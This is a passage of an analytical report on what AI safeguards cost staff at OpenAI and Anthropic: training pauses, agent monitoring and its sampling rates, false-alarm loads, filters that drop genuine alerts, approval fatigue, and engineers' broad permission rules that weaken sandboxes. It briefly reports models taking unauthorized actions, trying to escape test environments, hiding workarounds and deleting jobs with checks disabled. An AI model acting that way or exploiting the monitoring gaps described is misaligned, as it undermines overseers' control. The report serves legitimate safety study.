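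Pauses follow incidents, whereas a review delays every new model, even if nothing is wrong with it. Staff may hardly notice the delay, because they haven't yet got used to the new model. If new models arrive every two months and each review takes a week, staff spend about 11% of their time using an older model than they otherwise would. If each new model makes them 10% faster, the reviews reduce their average speed by about 1%.

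Requiring models to pass a review before staff can use them could slow work more at a company like Anthropic, where METR traced faster research to unreleased models. Anthropic's August account of its security work doesn't describe such a review. It does mention that the company is developing controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends.

Reviews can also interrupt training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Writing this documentation takes researchers' time even if the run never stops, and if the run has to wait, its processors may sit idle.

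### How large were the stoppages?

Two weeks is 3.8% of a year, and 11 days is 3.0%. These percentages apply only to the work that stopped.

| Company and stoppage | What stopped | How long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-horizon model | Limited internal access to one model | Not published | Use of other models |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Frontier inference in research clusters with code execution or internet-capable tools | Varied by workload | A more limited way to execute code, restored early |
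| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Not stated |
| OpenAI, September | Frontier reinforcement learning and internal inference | 11 days | Agents' tests of the company's own defences |
| Anthropic, after the July disclosures | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still closed on August 31 | Lower-risk environments |

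To estimate how much a stoppage slows the whole company, we also need to know how much of its progress depends on the stopped work and how much of the loss other work makes up. A rough formula is

loss over a year = (days stopped / 365) × s × (1 − r),

where s is the share of progress that depends on the stopped work and r is the share of the loss that staff recover by doing something else. If s and r are both one half, a two-week stoppage slows the company by about 1% over the year.

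The value of r is very hard to measure. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the extra computing power used by other models offset about 85% of the drop. Setting r to 0.85 would assume that an hour of computing on another model was worth as much as an hour on Astra. That may have been true for a researcher testing a general method, but r was close to zero for one studying Astra itself.

If the next model can't be finished until a particular training run ends, and no other work can make up the time, the two-week pause delays the model by two weeks and the company loses the full 3.8% for the year. The ten-week project discussed earlier lost the same percentage because a safeguard slowed its agents by 10%. But that safeguard would slow every later project too, so over several years the company would lose more to it than to a single two-week pause.

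Anthropic's pause is hard to put into the formula. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Anthropic hasn't said what share of its training used the higher-risk environments. If the share was 5%, several weeks without them might have made little difference, unless models learned skills there that they didn't learn in the others.

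OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work because existing defences had failed. If better sandboxes would have prevented the incidents, much of the lost time was due to weak sandboxes. A company that attributes all of it to safety measures will overestimate how much a good safeguard reduces usefulness.

### Engineers moved to security work

Building safeguards takes staff away from other work. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers, rotated some researchers out of training work and paused development of most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

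Anthropic doesn't say how much time this took in total. If each of the 150 engineers spent ten weeks on the new work, that would be 1,500 weeks, or 60,000 hours at 40 hours a week. Answering 10.8 million approval prompts at 20 seconds each would take the same amount of time. Neither a block rate nor a log of prompts would include any of these hours.

Some of those hours probably went into reliability work that Anthropic would have wanted anyway. The improvements should also last, so it would be fairer to spread the hours over several years than to count them all against one spring. The effect on research is less clear. Product engineers don't normally train models, so moving them may have delayed new features much more than new models. Moving researchers out of training would have affected research more, but Anthropic doesn't say how many moved.

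OpenAI seems to have done something similar on a large scale. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and the article doesn't say how many engineers that was or how long they stayed.

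The same article quotes Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, as writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. Anthropic's April drive began months before the July incidents, which is evidence against the strongest version of that claim. OpenAI's reported reassignment came after the attack on Hugging Face, when leaving the defences unchanged could easily have led to further stoppages.

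## What does monitoring cost the people whose agents are monitored?

A monitored agent can have the same network access, credentials and model as an unmonitored one. But another model, the monitor, has to read what the agent did, and a person has to investigate whatever it flags. How much of this burden falls on the engineer using the agent depends mostly on whether the monitor can stop the run or only reads a record afterwards.

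A monitor that reviews an agent's work hours later doesn't delay that work. It also can't prevent what the agent has already done, so it works best against damage that staff can undo. A monitor that can stop a run has to check each action before it goes ahead. Anthropic's online monitor usually takes seconds. If each check takes two seconds and an agent acts about every 80 seconds, the agent's work takes 2.5% longer.

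| Who bears the burden | Reading records afterwards | Stopping a run |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer using the agent | No wait, but perhaps questions later | A short wait at each check and a longer one after a false alarm |
| The person who investigates alerts | Can work through them in batches | Has to answer quickly if someone's work has stopped |
| The computing budget | A model reads all the records or a sample | A model checks every action it might need to stop |
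| Staff whose prompts are recorded | The company keeps their prompts, and a colleague may read them | The same, if the monitor reads prompts and the company keeps them |

The damage from a false alarm depends on what the monitor does next. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations that blocks a model's attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitor for its long-horizon model only pauses the session. Ending a run can waste all the work so far, while a pause lasts only until the user notices it. Companies may run an evaluation hundreds or thousands of times, so losing one run does little harm, but an engineer usually runs her job only once.

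### What Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes the company's after-the-fact monitoring, which covers most internal users and uses two monitors. One reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. Among outputs that include reasoning, it checks all those from the most common agent programs and 5% of the others that show signs of tool use.

The other monitor also reads the prompts. It samples 25% of the exchanges in which those common programs take an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and everything the output-only monitor flagged. A 25% sample covers more than it seems to, because most sessions contain many actions. In a session with ten, the chance that the monitor samples at least one is

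1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the sampling rates were the same by August, and roughly half of all text from common agent programs reached this monitor at some point. An engineer can therefore expect a model to read some of her prompts in nearly every long session.

Anthropic doesn't say how much computing the monitors use. If the prompt-reading monitor receives the agent's full context at each sampled action, it processes about a quarter as much text as the agent does. The monitor in April was Opus 4.6, which is less capable than Mythos Preview and presumably cheaper to run, so it probably added well under a quarter to the cost of running the agent.

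The output-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read. The early version of the prompt-reading monitor flagged 0.3%. After Anthropic let it reason before answering, it flagged 1%, about three times as much, although the traffic may also have changed between the two measurements. Reasoning improved detection on most of Anthropic's tests, in one case from 70% to 93%.

A second stage then discards 95% of the prompt-reading monitor's flags and summarises the rest, so about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. Across the whole system, people read about 50 transcripts a week. Anthropic doesn't say how long each takes, but 50 transcripts would take about 17 hours at 20 minutes each, which is less than half of one person's working week, or 100 hours at two hours each, which is a full week's work for two and a half people.

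The April update has no figure for how monitoring affects the staff whose agents it covers, and ai.rud.is mentions none in its summary of the August report. The update's one figure for staff time is for related work. Researchers spent "tens of hours" reading transcripts by hand to check the models that monitored training and scored evaluations. Testing the monitors also takes specialists' time, and a METR staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring system for internal use.

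That August report, as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, still put human review at about 50 transcripts a week. Mint gave the same number in September, after Anthropic had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. So people seem to read as many transcripts as they have time for, with the filter discarding more as traffic grows.

### Why most alerts are false

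Here is a hypothetical example. Staff run 1,000,000 agent sessions in a month, of which 10 are truly serious, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The number of false alarms is

(1,000,000 − 10) × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.

If the monitor also catches nine of the ten serious sessions, reviewers get about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than 1% of them are genuine. This is an example of the base-rate problem. The monitor correctly clears 99.9% of harmless sessions, but those sessions outnumber the serious ones by about 100,000 to one, so false alerts still far outnumber real ones.

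The review time follows directly:

review hours = alerts × minutes per alert / 60.

At ten minutes per alert, the reviewers need 168 hours, about one full-time job. If the false alarm rate is 1% instead, they get about 10,000 alerts and need nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten full-time jobs, to find the same nine serious sessions.

False alarms waste more time if the monitor can stop runs. If each of the 1,000 false alarms ends a four-hour run halfway through, the agents lose 2,000 hours of work, on top of the reviewers' 168 hours. If each one instead pauses the run for 30 minutes, the agents lose 500 hours.

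Anthropic's real flag rates are closer to 1% than to 0.1%, though they measure shares of traffic rather than sessions and include correct flags. The example's ten serious sessions in a million are also plausible. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about getting round an obstacle, or tried to make the workaround harder to notice, in fewer than two completions (single model responses) per million. A session contains many completions, so the rate per session would be higher.

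The numbers were much larger when Anthropic investigated the cybersecurity incidents that came to light in the summer. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and evaluations, and the first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those, which would have taken people about 1.5 million hours at ten minutes each. The scan picked out the four incidents Anthropic already knew about.

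### What the filter throws away

With a second stage like Anthropic's, which discards 95% of flags, the 10,000 alerts in the example become about 500, and the review takes 83 hours instead of nearly 1,700. But the filter also discards some genuine alerts. Anthropic tested its filter by adding five transcripts from an internal attack exercise to a day's traffic, and the filter passed four of them on for review. By August, thezvi calculates, the second stage was cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alerts.

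The second stage also didn't pass two real accidents on to a person, though the monitor had flagged both. In each, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a cluster. Anthropic thinks the filter probably dropped them because it concentrates on the kinds of behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe.

That is a reasonable priority for a safety team with time to review 50 transcripts a week, but it is much less useful to the people whose computing jobs disappeared. A quick warning might have saved them from rerunning some of those jobs. If preventing ordinary accidents counts as usefulness, a monitor tuned this way takes up computing power and records people's prompts but is of little use to them. Anthropic could send alerts about such accidents to the engineer who started the session instead of to a researcher. This would take almost none of the safety team's time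 but would interrupt the engineer more often.

Halving the share of traffic that the monitor samples roughly halves the alerts and the review hours, but makes the monitor more likely to miss a serious action that happens only once. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitor has a one in 500 chance of reading any given action. Sampling works much better against repeated behaviour. If an agent does the same thing 1,000 times, the monitor has about an 86% chance of reading at least one instance at that rate.

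### When reviewers dismiss a correct alert

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge every environment the automated monitors flagged, and problems began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

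This case concerns training environments, not the agents that staff use for their work. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed or attribute those mistakes to overload, but overload is a plausible cause. If 99 of the last 100 alerts were false, a reviewer with a long queue has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and may read it less carefully. People who answer too many approval prompts also become less careful.

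Reviewers of agent sessions may be even more prone to this mistake. Reviewers of training environments dismissed correct flags even though flaws were fairly common. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments during its April freeze and reinstated them only once they were fixed. In the example above, by contrast, a reviewer would open more than 100 alerts, on average, for each serious session.

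A more sensitive monitor can weaken the whole safeguard if it gives reviewers too much extra work. Suppose a monitor catches nine of ten serious sessions, but overworked reviewers wrongly dismiss three of those nine alerts, so the company acts on six. The company then installs a monitor that catches all ten but produces three times as many alerts. If the extra work makes reviewers dismiss half of the genuine ones, the company acts on only five, even though a test of the monitor alone would show an improvement from 90% to 100%.

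Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make the flags more precise. If stricter criteria doubled the time per alert in the example from ten minutes to 20, the review would take 336 hours. More precise flags would reduce the number of alerts, but the owners would have to spend some time helping to refine the flags.

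### Does being recorded change how staff work?

A record of what an agent did usually includes what its user asked for. Anthropic also plans to monitor people's work more broadly. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company says it plans to have "eyes on everything", with central logs of all critical AI development activity. It would use AI to search those logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

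Colleagues currently read few prompts. Fifty transcripts a week come to 2,600 a year, so in a company of 5,000 people, the average employee would have one read about every two years. Someone who runs many agents on sensitive systems would presumably have more read. Employees can't know in advance which sessions a colleague will read.

Staff might respond to monitoring by writing clearer instructions, which would also help a reviewer judge what the user had authorised. They might also avoid asking an agent questions that make them look ignorant, or keep it away from anything personal. Most of the large body of research on monitored employees concerns a different kind of monitoring.

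*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, with an average correlation of −0.01. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress. The correlation was 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress between people. Workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

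These results don't show whether monitoring makes agents safer. Employers in this research were mostly trying to get more or better work out of people, whereas Anthropic uses monitoring to detect rare events such as sabotage or deception by a model. That could be well worth doing even if nobody worked any faster. We also can't infer from a correlation measured in people how a model's behaviour would change under monitoring.

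The findings on stress are more relevant to the staff themselves, but they may not apply in full. An engineer may not mind a system that checks whether her agent is about to delete somebody's jobs, because it doesn't measure how hard she works. She may mind if her manager can search the same logs when deciding whether to promote her. The monitoring could be identical in both cases, so the company's rules about who may read the logs could matter more to her than how much the system records.

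Transparency about monitoring is harder at AI companies than in most workplaces, because a published description of a monitor's gaps could end up in a model's training data. Anthropic cut those details from the public version of its April update but made the removed text available to its technical employees. At least some of the people whose agents are monitored can therefore read about the monitoring's weaknesses, though they can't learn from that text who has read their prompts.

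Records can also protect the people being monitored. ai.rud.is recounts a case from the August report in which an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. One of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic learned about the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a record.

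## When do staff go around safeguards?

An engineer who gets tired of answering Codex's approval prompts can write a rule that lets certain commands run outside the sandbox without approval. Trębacz and colleagues examined OpenAI's internal traffic and found "a sizable minority" of users whose rules allowed every command beginning with "python".

Python is a programming language, and the rest of the command tells the computer which program to run. An agent can write a program and then run it, so a rule that seems to cover only one tool lets the agent do nearly anything the engineer could do. One configuration file went further and always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without the usual checks.

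Trębacz and colleagues describe two other ways that users respond to friction. Some switch to full access, where the sandbox enforces no rules and only the model's training limits what it does. Others keep the prompts but approve commands without fully understanding them, because they lack the expertise or are tired of reviewing. This response is the hardest to detect, because the log shows only that a person saw the request and approved it.

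OpenAI doesn't say how large the minority was, or how many of its staff use full access or approve things they don't understand. It was also introducing an automated reviewer to replace the prompts, so it had a reason to emphasise the prompts' drawbacks. Still, the finding about the rules is fairly credible, because a company gains little by admitting that its own employees had weakened its sandbox so much.

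### Permissive settings among Claude Code users

Anthropic has published more detailed figures, but they cover Claude Code users in general, not its own staff. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule letting the agent run some commands without asking. Five percent allowed every command. Another 43% had rules allowing Python or a similar language, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice to allowing every command.

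If those are percentages of all active users, as the wording suggests, 49.5% had written a rule and 48% had written a broad one, so only 1.5% had written just narrow rules. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. This figure counts sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it, and some users may have been working on disposable machines where an agent can do little damage. Anthropic also says that 62% of users had either turned the checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. Because that figure combines a drastic step with a mild one, it is weak evidence of how many people work without protection.

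Users approved 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. Anthropic suggests that many people approve the prompts by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show this, because a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99%. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as when a plan solves the wrong problem. The lower approval rate for plans does suggest that people read them, but finding out whether they read permission prompts would require showing them a request for a dangerous action.

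### What testers did with a dangerous prompt

Anthropic did this in the study mentioned earlier, with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The dangerous command appeared partway through each session, and approving it didn't run anything harmful.

The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

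| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both auto mode and the tester to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers added little because they refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode wrongly let through, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

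The testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Choosing at random when the dangerous command appeared would rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did so.

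Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have read the commands, and others may have read them without recognising the danger. Showing people fewer prompts would probably help, but it wouldn't make them reliable reviewers.

### Would an AI company's staff do better?

An engineer whose own training run is at risk has much more reason than the paid testers to read a command closely. Some of Anthropic's employees do refuse dangerous actions, and some of the 52 real cases that the company used to test auto mode came from those refusals.

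An engineer may also have information that a tester and auto mode lack. If her agent asks to cancel one of several jobs with similar names, she may know which one belongs to a colleague. The study used clearly dangerous commands, so it probably favoured a reviewer that judges a command mostly by its text.

But by the earlier rough estimate, an engineer supervising four agents would get a prompt about every five minutes if she answered them all herself. She would pass 50 prompts after about four hours, so by the afternoon, the 5% rate might be more relevant to her than the 17% rate.

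Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The study supports this for obvious dangers, but it doesn't compare auto mode with careful reviewers. The 13.6% catch rate could mean that every tester notices about one danger in seven, or that one tester in seven reads carefully and the others don't read at all. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show which is true. If the second is true, a company could give its most sensitive approvals to the careful people.

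Anthropic paid for the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a modest bias to explain, but the choice of commands and testers could have made it much larger than it would be among Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand.

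Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026, using only sessions its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These people were doing their own work, so the comparison is more realistic than the tester study. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would turn up in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Some users also save manual approval for their riskiest work.

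### The compliance budget

Research on why employees ignore security rules predates coding agents. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and found that people weigh the personal drawbacks and benefits of following a rule, along with what they think it does for the organisation. The "compliance budget" is the limited effort a person is willing to put into security before the rules stop seeming worth following.

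In its summary of that work, the slide deck *Designing for the Human Element in Security* adds that the burden people perceive matters more than the burden anyone can measure, and that the burden adds up across tasks. So a five-second prompt may feel much more burdensome if it interrupts a difficult thought.

Suppose an engineer will tolerate 30 minutes of security work a day. Approval prompts take 20 of those minutes and access requests take the other ten. If the company adds a safeguard that takes even three minutes, she will be over her limit and may write a broad rule that gets rid of the prompts. A company that measured only compliance with the new safeguard would miss this, because her workaround weakened a different safeguard.

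Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, tested the idea on a larger scale, with 126 interviews at an energy company and a survey that drew 1,256 responses. The interviews suggested that employees broke rules when following them took too much effort, when they didn't see why the rules mattered, or when the approved method didn't work. For example, the company's encrypted USB drives were too small for the files.

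One survey question described a group of employees who had to share files before a deadline. Some of them didn't have permission to open the files, and arranging access took about a week. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to the whole group. Respondents rated this the second riskiest option, with a severity of four out of five. In their comments, most said that missing the deadline would definitely have consequences, while breaking the rule only might.

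These people knew they were taking a risk, so more training about the danger might not have changed their choice, but getting access in an hour instead of a week probably would have. The survey asked about an imaginary situation, though, and some people might have acted differently with real files.

### Shadow security

Some employees who break security rules still try to protect information. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews at a large multinational company. All 118 interviewees understood that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they actively protected it. But 53 said security measures had blocked their main work, and 43 described unofficial ways of dealing with this.

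Employees who care about security but think they can't follow the official policy may devise their own arrangements, which Kirlappos and colleagues call "shadow security." One person copied files to an unencrypted USB drive and deleted them afterwards, believing this was reasonably safe, but deleted files are often easy to recover.

Some of the most understandable workarounds happened while staff were waiting for access. One interviewee described a new team member who waited about four months for access to the systems he needed and used other people's logins in the meantime. His own access came through shortly before he was due to leave. Managers often went along with this because they too put getting the work done first.

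The interviews are good evidence that staff do these things, but weaker evidence of how often, because the company recruited volunteers through its newsletter and the counts depend on how researchers sort the answers. In the 2013 paper, half the employees had shared passwords so that colleagues could get access quickly. The 2014 paper mentions 13 people who described using colleagues' accounts for much the same reason. It reanalyses interviews from the group's earlier work, so the two papers are probably about the same company and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

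### What changes when users can rewrite their own tools?

The people in those interviews worked in areas such as customer service, finance and network maintenance, and few of them could have changed the software that got in their way. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a Bentham's Gaze post about research at University College London, says that organisations have to assume employees are novices in security. It criticises companies for then giving them advice that only a skilled person with spare time could follow. Many staff who use agents at AI companies are highly skilled but have little spare time.

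Skilled staff can work around a safeguard with less effort. If a rule that lets an agent through takes a minute to write and each prompt takes 20 seconds to answer, the rule makes up the time after three prompts. A rule written for one urgent evening can also still be letting an agent through months later, whereas an employee who emails a restricted file has to do it again next time. On this point, the compliance budget probably applies even more strongly to engineers than to the people it was meant to describe.

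Engineers should in principle be better at judging the risk, but someone can be very good at training models and know little about attacks on software. When she sets a rule that lets an agent run Python, she may also be thinking only of the test scripts she runs every day, and not of everything else the agent could do with it. Anthropic's figures suggest that this kind of rule is very common among people who use coding agents.

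Skilled people can also build a replacement for a safeguard they dislike. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype built by Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company and Anthropic customer. Nuro's engineers hated answering permission prompts, but skipping the checks was too dangerous for the company to allow. Zhou's prototype used a small model to check each action, approved the routine 90%, and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

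This resembles shadow security, since Zhou wanted to remove the friction and keep some protection. But shadow security is usually invisible to the security team, and the article doesn't suggest that he hid the prototype from them. The article also doesn't say how many dangerous actions the prototype would have missed, so we can't tell whether it would have weakened Nuro's protection.

Some engineers add checks when they think the work calls for it. Chad Kunsman, who works on cloud systems at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he wanted the speed of working without permission checks. But when he works on production infrastructure, he switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand. He weighs the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they aren't a representative sample, but Kunsman's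 reasoning is close to what Beautement and colleagues describe.

The python rules at OpenAI look different, because Trębacz and colleagues don't report that the staff who wrote them added any protection of their own. So the compliance budget seems to fit AI companies' staff fairly well, but there is little evidence that they practise shadow security.

### Workarounds that nobody chose that day

An agent can also follow a workaround that a person set up earlier and forgot. This happened in the incident at Anthropic where an employee's unmonitored agents deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, old instructions that probably nobody had revisited caused the main agent to start its sub-agents with their permission checks off.

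This makes the employee's motives less important than they were in the older studies. A person who uses a colleague's password knows she is doing it, but here the employee may not have known that the checks were off. The agent followed the instructions whether or not they had ever been a sensible response to friction.

An exemption from a safeguard can also make its effects harder to see. For 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's outside contractors for human feedback used models without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. The setting that turned the classifiers off also stopped the company from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. These contractors were rating models, not running agents for research, and a later review of the retained transcripts found no worrying misuse.

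### Personal accounts and unapproved agents

If a company's agents are too restricted, an employee could use an unapproved agent or do company work through a personal account. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published descriptions of their safeguards don't mention any employee doing this, and neither does the summary of METR's Frontier Risk Report.

In the closest case, from April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key that gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, they could reach that model for about two weeks. They got access they weren't supposed to have, which is different from an employee avoiding a slow safeguard. In the incident with the deleted jobs, the employee's AI use wasn't logged, but that doesn't mean the employee used a personal account.

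Such behaviour may be rare, because staff at the leading companies already have plenty of access to the best models, and a personal account would normally give them a weaker one. This applies much less when a company withdraws its models. During OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, for example, a competitor's agent could have been better than anything an OpenAI researcher was allowed to use.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence either way. A company's logs of its own agents wouldn't show what staff do with another company's agents. METR also let companies redact or anonymise any of their non-public information, and says it was fairly reluctant to push back on redactions. Employees have little reason to volunteer such stories. The energy company's staff talked openly about breaking rules, but only after their employer promised no reprisals.

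### Settings that staff cannot change

The most direct response to staff going around safeguards is to take the choice away. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, the documentation for Codex administrators, describes two kinds of control. A "requirement" can fix settings such as the sandbox mode, the approval policy and the choice of reviewer, and users can't override it. A "managed default" is a starting value that users can change during a session, but Codex restores it at the next launch.

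A managed default helps when staff forget to turn a safeguard back on. Suppose an engineer turns on full access on Monday for one awkward task. If her change were permanent, her agents might still be working without a sandbox on Friday. With a managed default, the change lasts only until she restarts Codex, though she can make it again after each restart.

OpenAI applies requirements to its own staff. *Running Codex safely* says that the company's configurations cover the desktop app, the command-line version and the code editor extension, so an engineer can't avoid them by opening a different version of Codex. The rules that Trębacz and colleagues found show that staff could still write some of their own exceptions at the time. OpenAI hasn't said whether staff can still do this.

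Kirlappos and colleagues warn that rigid technical controls may prevent workarounds but leave employees disgruntled and less willing to cooperate with security. One person they interviewed carried two company laptops because he couldn't do all of his work on the locked one. The researchers expected that people in this position might eventually travel with only the less restricted laptop and do everything on it. At an AI company, an engineer could similarly move all her work to whichever agent or environment had the fewest restrictions.

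Some enforced blocks leave the user a way to proceed. Auto mode won't send a company's code or secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. A user who still wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This at least makes sending them a deliberate act by a person, and it is slow enough that nobody would do it hundreds of times a day.

Companies can also punish people who break the rules, but this works badly when almost everyone breaks them. Kirlappos and colleagues mention a company that threatened instant dismissal for breaking any of its main security rules. Carrying out the threat would have meant dismissing half its workforce every month.

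### Making the workaround unnecessary

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to remove the reason for the workaround by letting an automated reviewer answer most of the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues report that, by the end of April 2026, sessions with the automated reviewer accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. But agents that rarely stop use more tokens, so the staff who used the reviewer could still be a minority. We also don't know how much of the remaining token use came from sessions with manual approval and how much from sessions with full access.

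According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If people write broad rules mainly to avoid prompts, auto mode should give them much less reason to write new ones. Neither company has reported how many old rules its staff later removed.

Rules written to avoid friction can remain after the friction is gone. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let an agent run any command, because they would let commands skip the reviewer. But the rules stay in the user's settings and take effect again when she switches to another mode. So an engineer who leaves auto mode to check her agent's work more closely could end up with less protection if she has forgotten a broad rule she wrote a year ago.

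A weaker safeguard that people keep on can give more protection than a strict one that they sometimes turn off. Suppose a strict safeguard stops 90% of dangerous actions when it is on, but staff turn it off in a quarter of sessions. If those sessions are no riskier than the rest, the safeguard stops 67.5% of dangerous actions overall. A milder safeguard that stops 75% when it is on, and that staff turn off in only 5% of sessions, would stop about 71%. The milder safeguard's advantage would be larger if staff turned the strict one off mainly for long, unattended runs, where an agent has more time to do damage.

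### Preventing accidental exposure

Anthropic already used sandboxes or auto mode's reviewer for the most autonomous kinds of internal use when it announced plans for controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. According to ai.rud.is, the company believes controls it has since added would very likely have stopped the sub-agents in the job deletion incident from skipping their checks. Its after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

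The word "accidentally" covers old instructions, forgotten settings and employees who don't realise that a tool lacks a sandbox. A company can deal with most of these by refusing to start an agent whose protections are missing. Engineers who never meant to remove the protections may be glad of the error message, but those who removed them on purpose will be annoyed and may look for another way around them. Anthropic hasn't said how its controls will handle deliberate removal, or whether staff will have a quick way to ask for an exception.

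Having somewhere to ask matters because staff who get no answer tend to stop asking. In the 2014 interviews, eight people said that the company had ignored security problems they reported. Kirlappos and colleagues conclude that a security team shouldn't assume its measures are working because nobody complains. They recommend checking how a measure affects people's work after it is introduced, and using the workarounds to find out what needs fixing. OpenAI did something similar when it found the python rules and presented them as evidence that the prompts themselves were making its systems less secure.

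## How can a company tell whether a safeguard is worth its friction?

Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI's automated reviewer as conservative enough for the company's security teams and "unobtrusive enough for our research and deployment workflows". They don't say how much friction would have been too much, or how much protection would have justified the friction. To work that out, a company has to estimate the harm a safeguard prevents and the work it delays. Ordinary logs record only some of the delays and almost none of the prevented harm.

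### What the friction metrics miss

OpenAI monitors several quantities while the reviewer is in use, and each leaves something out:

| Metric | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | How often the agent asks to leave the sandbox | Tasks the agent abandons without asking, and tasks nobody gives it |
| Approvals and refusals | How the reviewer decides | Whether a refusal was right, and how much work it disrupted |
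| Added delay | How long the agent waits for a decision | Whether anybody needed the result sooner |
| User overrides | How often a user insists on a refused action | Users who give up or do the job by hand |
| Frequently flagged commands | Where most of the requests come from | A rare command whose refusal ruins a long experiment |

These metrics can also improve for bad reasons. A broad rule for Python commands, for example, lowers the escalation rate but weakens the sandbox.

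None of the five counts the time people spend supervising. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, argues that productivity research should count this effort as well as output. A company could estimate the time by asking a few employees at random moments whether they are dealing with a safeguard.

A company has to test separately how well a safeguard protects it, because dangerous actions are too rare in its own traffic for it to learn this from real use. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested how well people oversee a programming agent by planting defects in its work. It separately measured how careful people thought they had been, what checks they visibly made, and whether they found and fixed the defect. Only the last measures protection. A company could similarly plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in ordinary sessions and count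 how many get through. It would have to do this sparingly, or staff might start to assume every alarming request is a test.

### Assigning a safeguard to teams at random

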